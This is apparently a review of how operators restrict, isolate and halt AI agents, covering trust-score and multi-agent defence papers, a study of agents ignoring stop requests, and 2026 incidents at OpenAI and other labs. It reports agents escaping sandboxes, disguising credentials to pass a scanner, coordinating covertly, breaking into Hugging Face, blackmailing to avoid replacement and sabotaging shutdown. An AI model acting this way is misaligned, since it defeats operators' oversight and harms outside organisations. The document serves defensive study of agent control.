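*AgentCap* decides how far to restrict an agent by keeping a running score of its behaviour. For each tool call, the agent must obtain a token, a short-lived permission for one action on one resource, and a gateway checks the token before passing on the call. Whether the agent gets a token depends partly on its trust score t, which lies between 0 and 1. After a normal outcome the score rises to

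t' = t + r(1 − t)

and after an anomaly it falls to

t' = t(1 − d)

By default, an agent starts with a score t of 0.8, a decay rate d of 0.3 and a recovery rate r of 0.01. Each anomaly removes 30% of the score, so three in a row reduce it to 0.560, 0.392 and 0.274. At 0.392 the agent loses write access, and at 0.274 the system revokes all its permissions and moves it to a sandbox, an isolated environment. A normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1.

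The paper varied one setting at a time across 23 configurations. In every configuration, the system eventually sandboxed an agent that kept behaving anomalously, after one anomaly at the harshest decay rate (0.7) and after ten at the mildest (0.1). Each trial also included one legitimate request, which the system always allowed, but one request per trial is too few to show much about how the system hinders innocent agents. Raising the recovery rate from 0.005 to 0.05 made no difference, presumably because the anomalies followed one another too closely for the score to recover.

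Recovery matters much more when anomalies are far apart. After one anomaly the score is 0.56, which is 0.44 below the maximum. To return to 0.8, the agent has to shrink that gap to 0.20. Each normal outcome multiplies the gap by 0.99, so the number of normal outcomes n must satisfy

0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20

The smallest n that does so is 79. It would be 16 at the fastest recovery rate in the tests and 158 at the slowest.

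An agent that has one anomaly in every 80 outcomes therefore never loses write access under the default settings. If the invoice agent makes four tool calls per invoice, and each counts as an outcome, it could send one supplier's bank details to a stranger every 20 invoices until a person intervened.

The formula also treats all anomalies alike. A request that states the wrong purpose lowers the agent's trust score as much as an e-mail containing every supplier's file. Requests that the system refuses automatically count as anomalies, but a call that it allows counts only if the company's own monitoring labels it anomalous, so a leak that nobody notices would presumably count as a normal outcome and raise the score. After a long clean record, the score approaches 1 and the agent reaches the sandbox only after four anomalies in a row instead of three, which also benefits an attacker who hijacks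 a trusted agent.

The same calculation can also restrict agents that have done nothing wrong. If every 50th outcome is a false alarm, the score settles into a cycle between about 0.48 and 0.68. The paper's sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so this agent could make no more payments after its first false alarm.

A high threshold for dangerous actions is still a good idea. Under the sample policy, one anomaly stops an agent with the default score from sending money until it has had 79 normal outcomes, and a company could set similar thresholds for e-mail and supplier files. But a score is best suited to repeated minor errors. If an action can do great harm the first time, the operator needs a separate rule that cuts off access whatever the score, and a person should decide when to restore it. *Beyond Zero* leaves that decision to the security team in some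 cases, whereas an AgentCap agent that has lost only its write access could regain it after about a hundred harmless reads.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, the full AgentCap system reduced the share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each result comes from a single run.

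These figures are better evidence for least privilege than for the trust score, because most of AgentCap's checks apply before an agent has done anything suspicious. One check depends on where an argument came from, so the agent can pay a recipient named in the user's request but not one who appears only in a document it has read. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded through arguments that the policy did not protect. A policy for the invoice agent could easily leave the payment reference unprotected in the same way.

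The experiment also shows that overly narrow permissions can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. A rival system, Progent, has the model write a policy while the agent runs. Its agents completed 68.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 78.4% under AgentCap, because its policies often blocked legitimate but unanticipated arguments. A company that hurriedly restricts a suspect agent's access may block useful work for the same reason.

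### Cutting links or removing an agent from a group

Many companies run agents in groups, where one agent's output becomes another's input. An operator who suspects one agent can cut its links to the others and let it keep running, or remove it. *SoK* rated the evidence on defences for such groups as weak, and most of that evidence came from preprints.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested the first approach. The system represents the group of agents as a network, examines their messages after each round of discussion, and deletes the outgoing links of any agent that looks compromised. That agent keeps running and can still receive messages, but it can no longer send them to the others.

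In one test, agents built on GPT-4o-mini answered general-knowledge questions in a chain while some of them spread false information. Over three rounds, the attack success rate rose from 29.1% to 45.9% without G-Safeguard and fell to 27.5% with it. For attacks through tools, it rose from 3.1% to 36.5% without the defence and ended at 3.0% with it. Cutting links therefore stopped the attack from spreading but did little to change the agents it had already reached. The models in these tests date from 2024, though later papers have used the method as a benchmark.

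*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) measured how much correct work a group of agents still does under three systems. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard isolate suspected agents, while the paper's own system, AcMAS, corrects an agent and keeps it in the group. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | Common-sense questions | School mathematics | Questions that need several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
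| No attack | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.1 |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Links cut by G-Safeguard | 78.9 | 63.9 | 35.5 |
| Isolation by BlindGuard | 73.5 | 58.1 | 33.2 |
| Correction by AcMAS | 98.6 | 81.3 | 61.9 |

Isolation recovered most of the lost performance on the first two tasks, but a loss of about 20 percentage points or more remained because other agents depended on the isolated agent's contribution. Correction left almost no loss. The designers of AcMAS ran this comparison. Their method detects misbehaviour from a model's internal activations, which a company that rents its model through an API usually can't see.

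Results from other 2026 designs also favour repair. Switching off the remedial step in *INFA-Guard* (2026) raised attack success after three rounds to 12.9%, a bigger deterioration than removing any other part caused. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) likewise found that repairing malicious sentences contributed most, though excluding malicious agents from the final vote also helped. The repairs roughly doubled the text the models had to process. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), isolating agents raised accuracy only from 81.2% to 82.9%, while combining isolation with outside fact-checking and adjusted trust between agents raised it to 86.7%.

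Repair is attractive in these experiments because the main harm is a wrong answer. If the line-item agent misreads an account number, another agent can correct the error. But correcting messages does not stop an agent with its own mailbox from sending files to a stranger.

Methods of removal also differ in how easily the operator can reverse them. *GroupGuard* (2026) permanently deletes an agent's outgoing links, but only after setting a trap to confirm that the agent is malicious. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) puts a compromised agent on standby, which removes its influence but allows it to return. The paper reports that this method lost less performance than the other systems it compared, in tests where only one agent was compromised in each round. Standby seems the better choice when the evidence is one alarm that is probably false, since permanent removal first needs confirmation like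 GroupGuard's.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, ran the most useful comparison for operators, because their agents controlled real devices. In their smart-home system, a planning agent wrote a schedule that contained an error. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and switched a lamp on and off. A third agent controlled two other devices and never used the schedule. The alarm came either before the assistant read the schedule (early) or 15 seconds after the assistant started work (late).

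| Response to the alarm | Faulty lamp commands, early / late | Correct answers, early / late | Commands from the unaffected agent, early / late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 0 / 13 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Cut the planner's links (G-Safeguard) | 17 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
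| Airlock: quarantine everything affected | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Airlock: smallest sufficient cut | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

Rejecting the schedule was by far the best response to an early alarm and kept all 45 answers correct, but it was useless after a late alarm because the assistant had already stored the error in its memory. Cutting the planner's links failed for the same reason. Stopping the whole team worked at either time but ended the assistant's service.

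Airlock avoids this by recording which agent has read what. When an alarm goes off, it traces the faulty output forward and blocks only the agents and actions it has reached. Across its main tests, Airlock blocked every faulty action after the alarm and preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that also let no faulty actions through. It needs an alarm that correctly identifies where the fault began, and Zhan and colleagues excluded agents that actively try to evade it.

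Stopping the invoice agent after it misreads an invoice may therefore be too late. The company also has to find the payment drafts, saved notes and messages that contain the wrong account number. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a survey of security in groups of agents, makes the related point that restricting one agent is not enough if another can still produce the same effect.

Airlock's smallest sufficient cut is the closest match to an agent that loses a duty but keeps its data. It removed the assistant's permission to control the lamp but let it continue answering questions. The lamp was safe, but after a late alarm the assistant gave about 33 answers based on the faulty schedule. Zhan and colleagues had decided in advance to accept wrong answers but not wrong lamp commands. In a finance department, an e-mailed answer may itself leak data, and a cut that still lets the agent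 answer questions would not prevent that.

Most of these experiments also stop too early to show whether a restriction lasts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers on agents that change their own memory, tools or procedures. It reports little evidence on removing everything that derives from a bad memory entry, or on what happens when the agent starts learning again. A low attack rate after three rounds is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe to reconnect.

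### Restrictions the agent is only told about

Telling an agent to stay away from a system, for example by rewriting the invoice agent's instructions to take it off payments, is easier than changing its permissions. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how often agents comply. He gave them working credentials for a server and a harmless task, such as checking how much disk space was free. When an agent connected, it received a notice asking automated visitors to do one of three things: leave ("deny"), slow down ("throttle"), or proceed but mention the notice ("warn"). The notice itself did not block the agent.

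The main experiment ran each of five models 20 times per signal. The table gives the results for "deny".

| Model | Runs in which the agent withdrew |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of the 3 in which it registered the notice |

Llama produced garbled output in most of its runs, so its result reflects confusion more than defiance. The other four models withdrew in 82.5% of their runs. All five are older than the models companies now deploy, and they differ enough from one another that an operator would have to test its own model.

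The throttle signal had no measurable effect. No agent mentioned slowing down, and the number of commands was about the same as without a notice. The task was a poor test of this signal, since Gemini needed only one command in 19 of its 20 runs with or without it. Still, the result does not support asking an agent to limit itself when software could impose the limit. The warning was no more useful, because no agent passed it on in 100 runs.

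An instruction from another source can also override the notice. In a smaller experiment, Munirathinam added a statement that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o-mini still withdrew in all five. Going ahead may be right if the statement is true, but an attacker can make the same claim in a planted instruction. A restriction that this claim can override therefore offers little protection against hijacking.

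Stopping an agent in the middle of its work was harder. Munirathinam had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini run a multi-step check of a server's health and, after the first or second command, sent a message telling them to halt. Neither model stopped in any of 40 runs, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average. They never acknowledged the message when it was part of a command's output, but in all 20 runs where it arrived in the conversation, they acknowledged it and finished the task anyway. Obedience at the start of a task is evidently a poor guide to obedience halfway through, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least obedient of the four working models at the start, stopped in 16 of 20 runs of the same check.

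Some of this disobedience may be a side effect of resistance to prompt injection. A halt request inside a command's output looks much like an injected instruction, which developers want models to ignore. Models that resist prompt injection better might therefore ignore such requests more often, though the study did not test this.

Munirathinam then tried a stop that didn't depend on the model. A program checked every tool result for the halt signal and ended the agent's loop when it found one. It stopped all 120 runs across six models before the agents took any further action, and it never interfered in 60 runs without a signal. On the same task, agents that only received the request stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those 28 were Gemini's. Because the program stops the loop by design, the result mainly confirms that the mechanism works with real models, including Claude Sonnet 5, the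 newest in the study.

This program has two weaknesses as a safeguard for the invoice agent. It controls only the loop it surrounds, so it can't prevent someone from using a stolen mailbox token. If it accepts a halt signal from any tool result, an attacker could also stop the agent by placing the signal in an invoice. A company should revoke the agent's credentials as well as halting the loop, and send the halt signal through a channel that outsiders can't write to.

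The invoice example gives a rough estimate of an instruction's value. Suppose the company takes the agent off payments after one alarm, leaves its data access unchanged and tells it not to open supplier files. If the agent obeys 82.5% of the time, the probability of harm falls from 4.3% to about 0.75%. The expected loss is then about $25,000, compared with $96,000 without the instruction and $23,600 if the company scopes the agent's data access. On these figures, an instruction removes most of the disadvantage of leaving access in place, but they assume that a dangerous agent obeys as often as a harmless one checking disk space. If it obeys only half the time, the expected loss is $53,000. An instruction costs almost nothing, so it is worth adding to a technical restriction, but it is a poor substitute for one.

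An agent may also react to learning that it will lose its work. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models acted as e-mail agents in a fictional company and discovered that it planned to replace them. Some threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled the plan. An explicit instruction against such behaviour made it rarer but did not eliminate it. Anthropic's researchers had built the scenario to leave the models few other options, so it can't show how often this would happen in a real company. In other experiments that Munirathinam cites, several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

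The agents in Anthropic's scenario could make their threats because they still had access to the company's e-mail when they learned of the plan to replace them. As in the CERT cases of demoted employees, the order of events matters, so an operator should revoke an agent's access before news of its replacement reaches any mailbox or file the agent can read.

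## How AI developers restricted their own agents in 2026

In 2026 several AI developers had to restrict their own agents after the agents went beyond the limits of a test or task. Unlike the experiments, these cases involved highly capable agents that reached real systems. OpenAI published the most detail. Its responses ranged from a monitor that pauses single sessions to a halt of all tool-using work by its most capable models. In its most serious incident, the narrowest response was to repair the system the agents had broken into and put the same model back to work, which failed within about a day.

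### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI built a general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods and gave employees limited access to it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models stopped and returned to the user when the sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around. In one test, its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and the model spent an hour getting past the sandbox to post them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

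In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a scanner blocked it for using a credential, it disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. A control that checks one action at a time might have allowed each step.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after these incidents. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to retain its instructions in long sessions, and built a monitor that analyzes the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews it and decides whether the agent may continue. Because the pause is short, a false alarm does little harm. But the user wants the task finished and may therefore approve too readily.

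To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives three examples:

- The agent launched a second coding agent with an option that skips approval prompts, although it didn't need that option.
- It noticed that a resource had disappeared, then logged in to other running machines under the same employee's name. It also tried to enter colleagues' machines and failed. It had no good reason to do either.
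- When its commands hung, it issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

The label "low-severity" is too mild for the third action, which did no harm only because it failed. The second action is a clear example of residual access, because the agent's credentials gave it access to the employee's other machines, which it had no reason to enter for the task. A monitor can prevent this only if it detects what the agent is doing, and this monitor failed to detect it.

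The replay is fairly weak evidence for restoring access. OpenAI published no numbers from it and acknowledged that a replayed session doesn't always produce the same misbehaviour, so chance may account for some of the improvement. OpenAI also tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure it had built them to catch. It still restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It did not publish the length of the pause or the number of false alarms, though it was still adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

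On the same day, OpenAI's security staff found evidence that agents in one of its evaluations had broken into another company. OpenAI had not extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to that evaluation.

### The partial fix before the Hugging Face attack

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, while looking for help with a cyber-security test. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. That model's agents were meant to work separately, but they had used an internal store of software packages to post messages to each other.

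METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI likewise found that most of the agents already had the answer but believed the scorer would require more. The scorer did not require more, and the attack did not raise their scores.

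OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, describes several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but the leaders who later handled the incident didn't know how significant this was. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about activity on the research network, which responders traced to the evaluation and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, advice that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported prominently.

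Odd network activity is weak evidence of trouble when a test asks agents to attack software, which may be why the staff let the test continue. But stopping it would have done very little harm, since no customer was waiting for the results and OpenAI could have run it again. In the expected-loss formula, C was close to zero, as it was for Teixeira, so even slight suspicion justified a halt.

The software store crashed on 4 July because the agents were using it so heavily. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store with tighter permissions. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

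OpenAI scoped this response carefully in many ways. It kept the evidence and removed a credential that many agents had shared. But the responders didn't understand what the message board was for, and cleared it only as a side effect of rebuilding the store. They also did not change the model. The agents that set up the second board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the internet access were available. Deleting the messages could not remove anything the model had learned from using them.

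Changing the agents' duties might have helped more than usual here. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board during the attack came from those 198. Removing those 198 tasks would have removed much of the agents' reason to look for outside help, but it would not have closed the route to the internet. OpenAI also worked out the pattern only afterwards.

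### What OpenAI stopped and what it allowed to return

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered its own connection to the break-in only on 20 July, after an alarm the day before about unusual activity on its internal systems.

By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some of them ran on a different model from the one behind the attack. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator rights over the software store. Agents can therefore reuse access that an earlier agent obtained, even after that agent has stopped running.

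In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders closed 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also blocked all runs of the evaluation and, at first, all outbound connections from research workloads that ran code in sandboxes.

Suspending the model took longer. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving its family and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Four days later it shut down one more saved version, which had been little used. An operator without a complete list of a model's copies may believe it has suspended the model while one is still running.

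OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how other work returned. Immediately after the incident, the company had paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. The restrictions then eased at different speeds:

- Running code came back first, fairly quickly, through a more limited and secure route.
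- OpenAI reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls and others needed more changes. Safety and alignment research had priority in moving to the new environments.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, stopped for two weeks for the latest models intended for release.
- The largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

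The evaluation behind the attack remained disabled, and OpenAI did not automatically clear its lower-risk cyber tests. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on products and other research continued. She cites outside estimates that the computing needed to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the full cost of the pause.

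OpenAI also restricted a model that had done nothing wrong. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it paused some work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Astra workloads could continue only in the most secure environments, and a significant number were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI had raised its estimate of H in the formula without learning anything new about p.

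### The 30-minute rule

In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes as it works. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that took part in the attack, and whenever Astra uses tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running these models.

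The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

Under the rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. Most alarms may still be false, as the earlier calculation showed, but halting an experiment for an hour or two does little harm. The rule would be harder to apply to a trading agent.

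The two half-hours add up, so an agent could act for an hour after the system first detected it. The invoice agent could copy about 500 supplier files in that time. The rule also depends on people following it. OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and it wants severe problems to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made its monitors better at recognising this behaviour after studying the incident, an advantage they would not have had in July. An earlier page might not have been enough, since the run continued after responders investigated the alarm of 27 June.

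### The incident of 20 September

A month after announcing the rule, OpenAI took hours to stop another agent. During a training run, the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and it got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's summary of OpenAI's timeline, the monitoring system detected the incident about 15 minutes later. A human reviewer started work three minutes after that, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot.

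OpenAI found that it had misinterpreted some alerts. When an agent had not obtained the information it was seeking, OpenAI took this as a sign that the agent had failed to get out, even if its requests had reached outside services. This assumption probably explains much of the delay, because it gives reviewers little reason to hurry. The monitoring system had also underrated the severity of some similar cases, and a low rating would keep the rule from applying.

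The assumption is dangerous because a request can leak data regardless of the response. If the invoice agent e-mails bank details to a stranger, the data has leaked even if the stranger never replies. Faster detection would not have helped much in September, because more than two hours of the delay came after the reviewer started.

OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other tool-using training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models. According to the statement that Digital Trends quotes, OpenAI would not end the pause until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

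A pause this wide made sense because the fault was in the network controls, and OpenAI had found other cases in which agents reached outside services by a similar route. Suspending one agent would have left that route open to the rest. The pause did not apply to less capable models or to work without tools. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on American government websites. OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

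OpenAI will not resume training the model involved. According to Mediafax, it plans to start a new run with additional alignment measures and tests. The events of July are a good reason to do so, because repairing the software store did not remove whatever the research model had learned there. A new run is expensive, but it removes this risk, while better network controls can only contain it.

### How the September pause ended

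OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's count of 11 days, which starts with the incident. The wider pause lasted about six days if counted from 25 September, when news of it came out.

The evidence for resuming came mostly from red-teaming by OpenAI's own agents. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), OpenAI claims only that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. The case for resuming therefore depended heavily on monitors detecting an escape and on staff or software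 stopping it in time. OpenAI says it improved both its monitoring and shutdown systems during the pause.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research discovered several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

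OpenAI now trains its most capable models in an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages in which they can practise browsing. This restricts the models' access to the real web but not their duty of learning to use it. OpenAI's statement says the agent found a way out of the offline world on 20 September, before the September pause, although some press reports presented the offline world as a result of that pause. The pause led to stronger barriers around it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have completed their safety training, so safety depends more on these barriers than it would for a released product.

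Resuming work also requires more documentation than before. Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star", so its current documents presumably fall short of it.

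Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as a model held back to allow more time to meet safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before it reaches customers. Restricting an agent before release is probably least disruptive, because no customer depends on it yet.

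### Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It has since resumed most of this work. Anthropic had once promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios notes that it rolled back that promise in February. The promise therefore no longer bound the company when it paused work in the summer.

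The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, stated its conditions for return most clearly. In August it reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to tightening controls on internet access, monitoring each run as it happened, and reviewing how it designs the tests and their environments before resuming them. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute had made these changes and could resume most evaluations.

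Publishing in advance the conditions for ending a pause makes it harder to lower the standard once staff want to resume their work. OpenAI did this in September too, but its second condition, "additional red-teaming", does not specify how much testing is enough or which results would keep the pause in place.

### The responses compared

| Case | What stopped | How long it took | Condition for return |
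|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | All internal use of the model | OpenAI published no figure | New safeguards and a replay of known failures; limited access returned |
| Hugging Face, first response | One shared service and the agents' credentials; the cyber evaluations for about two days | Nine days from the agents' gaining administrator rights to the shutdown of the service | Repair of the known weaknesses; the agents were on the internet again within about a day |
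| Hugging Face, second response | The evaluation, then tool-using research work and the model's whole family | Nine days from the first intrusion at Hugging Face to containment, and 18 to the shutdown of the last known version of the model | Review of each workload; the research model stayed in restricted storage |
| OpenAI, 20 September | One training run, then all tool-using work by the most capable models | About two and a half hours to stop the run; 11 days until training resumed | Repair of the gap and more red-teaming; the model does not return to training |
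| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks' pause for the training environments | Most work has resumed |
| AI Security Institute | Its highest-risk cyber evaluations | Most activity could resume around 1 October | Three changes announced in August |

OpenAI contained the September incident far faster than the Hugging Face attack. That does not prove the 30-minute rule worked, because the September agent was alone and staff apparently missed the deadline. Comparing the two responses to the Hugging Face agents is more useful. The first removed the access that responders knew about, while the second also removed the model, its copies and the accounts it had created.

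### Criticism and the limits of self-reporting

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in what it considered the highest-risk work. This explains what went wrong but is a weak defence, because OpenAI had classed the evaluation as lower-risk even though it asked agents to attack software with some safeguards off.

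OpenAI now partly agrees with its critics. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying blog post, OpenAI wrote "should" instead of "could". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also acknowledged that the company could have responded to the incidents faster.

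*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the technical report for including almost none of the models' reasoning, unlike METR's report, and none of the employees' reasoning. The lack of model reasoning is less serious, because OpenAI's blog post quotes the agents at length. The lack of employee reasoning matters more to anyone who has to decide whether to suspend an agent. OpenAI has published what its on-call staff decided on 27 June but not why, and their reasons would help other operators avoid the same decision.

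Self-reported cases also include only the incidents that a company has found. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, during a review of past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that reports no serious circumvention since a restriction began may not have discovered one yet.

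These cases also don't show which restriction worked. After July OpenAI changed its networks, sandboxes, monitoring and training at nearly the same time, so any improvement could come from one of them or from all four. OpenAI hasn't published how often the 30-minute rule interrupted harmless work, so nobody outside the company can compare that disruption with the harm the pauses prevented.

Monitoring the chain of thought is imperfect because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acts. Forlini notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has demonstrated this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that OpenAI knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Outsiders can't check that claim without access to the training.

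Opinions also differ on whether the pauses were long enough. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause and argued that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whatever the exact delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will do so, and that it will depend partly on market pressure. OpenAI's plan leaves room for this pressure. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the models will stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that OpenAI has not described these safeguards.

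Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that some security experts think ordinary network restrictions may no longer contain the models with the strongest cyber skills, and that these models may need completely isolated test environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that physically disconnecting data centres would be worthwhile. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, he expects that developers would have to station research teams at data centres around the world. A developer could reduce that burden by isolating only the cyber evaluations that run with safeguards off, where the potential harm is greatest and a delay affects the fewest people.

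## What organisations that use agents restrict and what they leave in place

OpenAI could stop its own tests with little disruption because no customer was waiting for the results, but a bank that uses agents to process loans has customers waiting every day. The evidence on how organisations like this bank restrict their agents comes mostly from unnamed sources, security companies and surveys, so it is less reliable than the developers' incident reports. It suggests that many of these organisations give agents lasting access, forget to withdraw it, and don't know how quickly they could withdraw it.

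### Tighter controls at American banks

Several large and mid-sized American banks are tightening controls on their own agents in response to the Hugging Face attack, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026). No bank had suffered a similar incident, but several set up teams to find out how OpenAI's models had got past their restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had the same weaknesses. Reuters named neither its sources nor the banks. The table shows how many sources described each measure.

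| Measure | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify the processes it has created | Four |
| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | Four |
| Giving agents fewer credentials and authorising fewer activities and systems | Two |
| Bringing agents into existing programmes for managing identities and access | Two |
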